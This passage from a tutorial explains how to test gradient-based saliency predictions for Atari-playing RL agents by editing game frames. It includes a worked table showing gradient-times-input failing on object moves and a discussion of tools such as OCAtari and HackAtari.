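5. Make the same changes to another object of similar size, as a control.
6. Compare each change in the output with the predictions, and repeat on many frames.

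In a frame stack, each edit has to be made in all four frames. The effect the gradient predicts for an edit is the sum of each pixel's slope times the change in that pixel. If an object on a black background is removed, gradient-times-input predicts that the output will fall by the object's total score. If the object is dimmed by 20%, the predicted fall is a fifth of that. Gradient-times-input makes no prediction for moving the object, but the position derivative predicts a change equal to the derivative times the distance moved.

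For example, the rising policy with the added unit that avoids the right-hand edge outputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 for a white sprite in columns 1 to 5. The sprite starts in column 3, and the position derivative is for a move to the right.

| Edit | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | Position derivative | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim to 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | none | −0.4 |
| Remove | −2 | −2 | none | −2 |
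| Move one column right | +1 | none | +1 | +1 |
| Move two columns right | +2 | none | +2 | −2 |

Someone who tested only the first two edits would find gradient-times-input completely accurate and might trust it on position too. The last row shows why the moves should cover the distances that matter in play. If a prediction has the wrong sign at those distances, the measured outputs should replace it. It also helps to let the agent play on from each edited state after the single-frame tests, because a change in a logit doesn't always change the action.

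Several tools allow these edits. ToyBox exposes the whole game state, but its games are rewrites of the originals. OCAtari allows memory edits in the original games. HackAtari builds on the same approach and supplies ready-made variations, including changes to game objects' colours.

Edited frames should show states that the game can reach through play, because training did not shape how the policy reacts to impossible ones. In Breakout, for example, a missing brick always comes with the points for hitting it. If a tester removes the brick but leaves the score unchanged, an agent that uses the score may react to the mismatch. Editing the game's memory and letting the game draw the frame avoids half-erased sprites and impossible overlaps, but it doesn't guarantee that the values in memory are consistent with each other.

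Recolouring is the hardest edit to keep within this limit, since many objects have only one colour during play. A small change in brightness at least stays close to familiar frames. A colour that the object takes elsewhere in the game is better still, unless it means something different there, as in Ms. Pacman, where ghosts are safe to eat when they turn blue.
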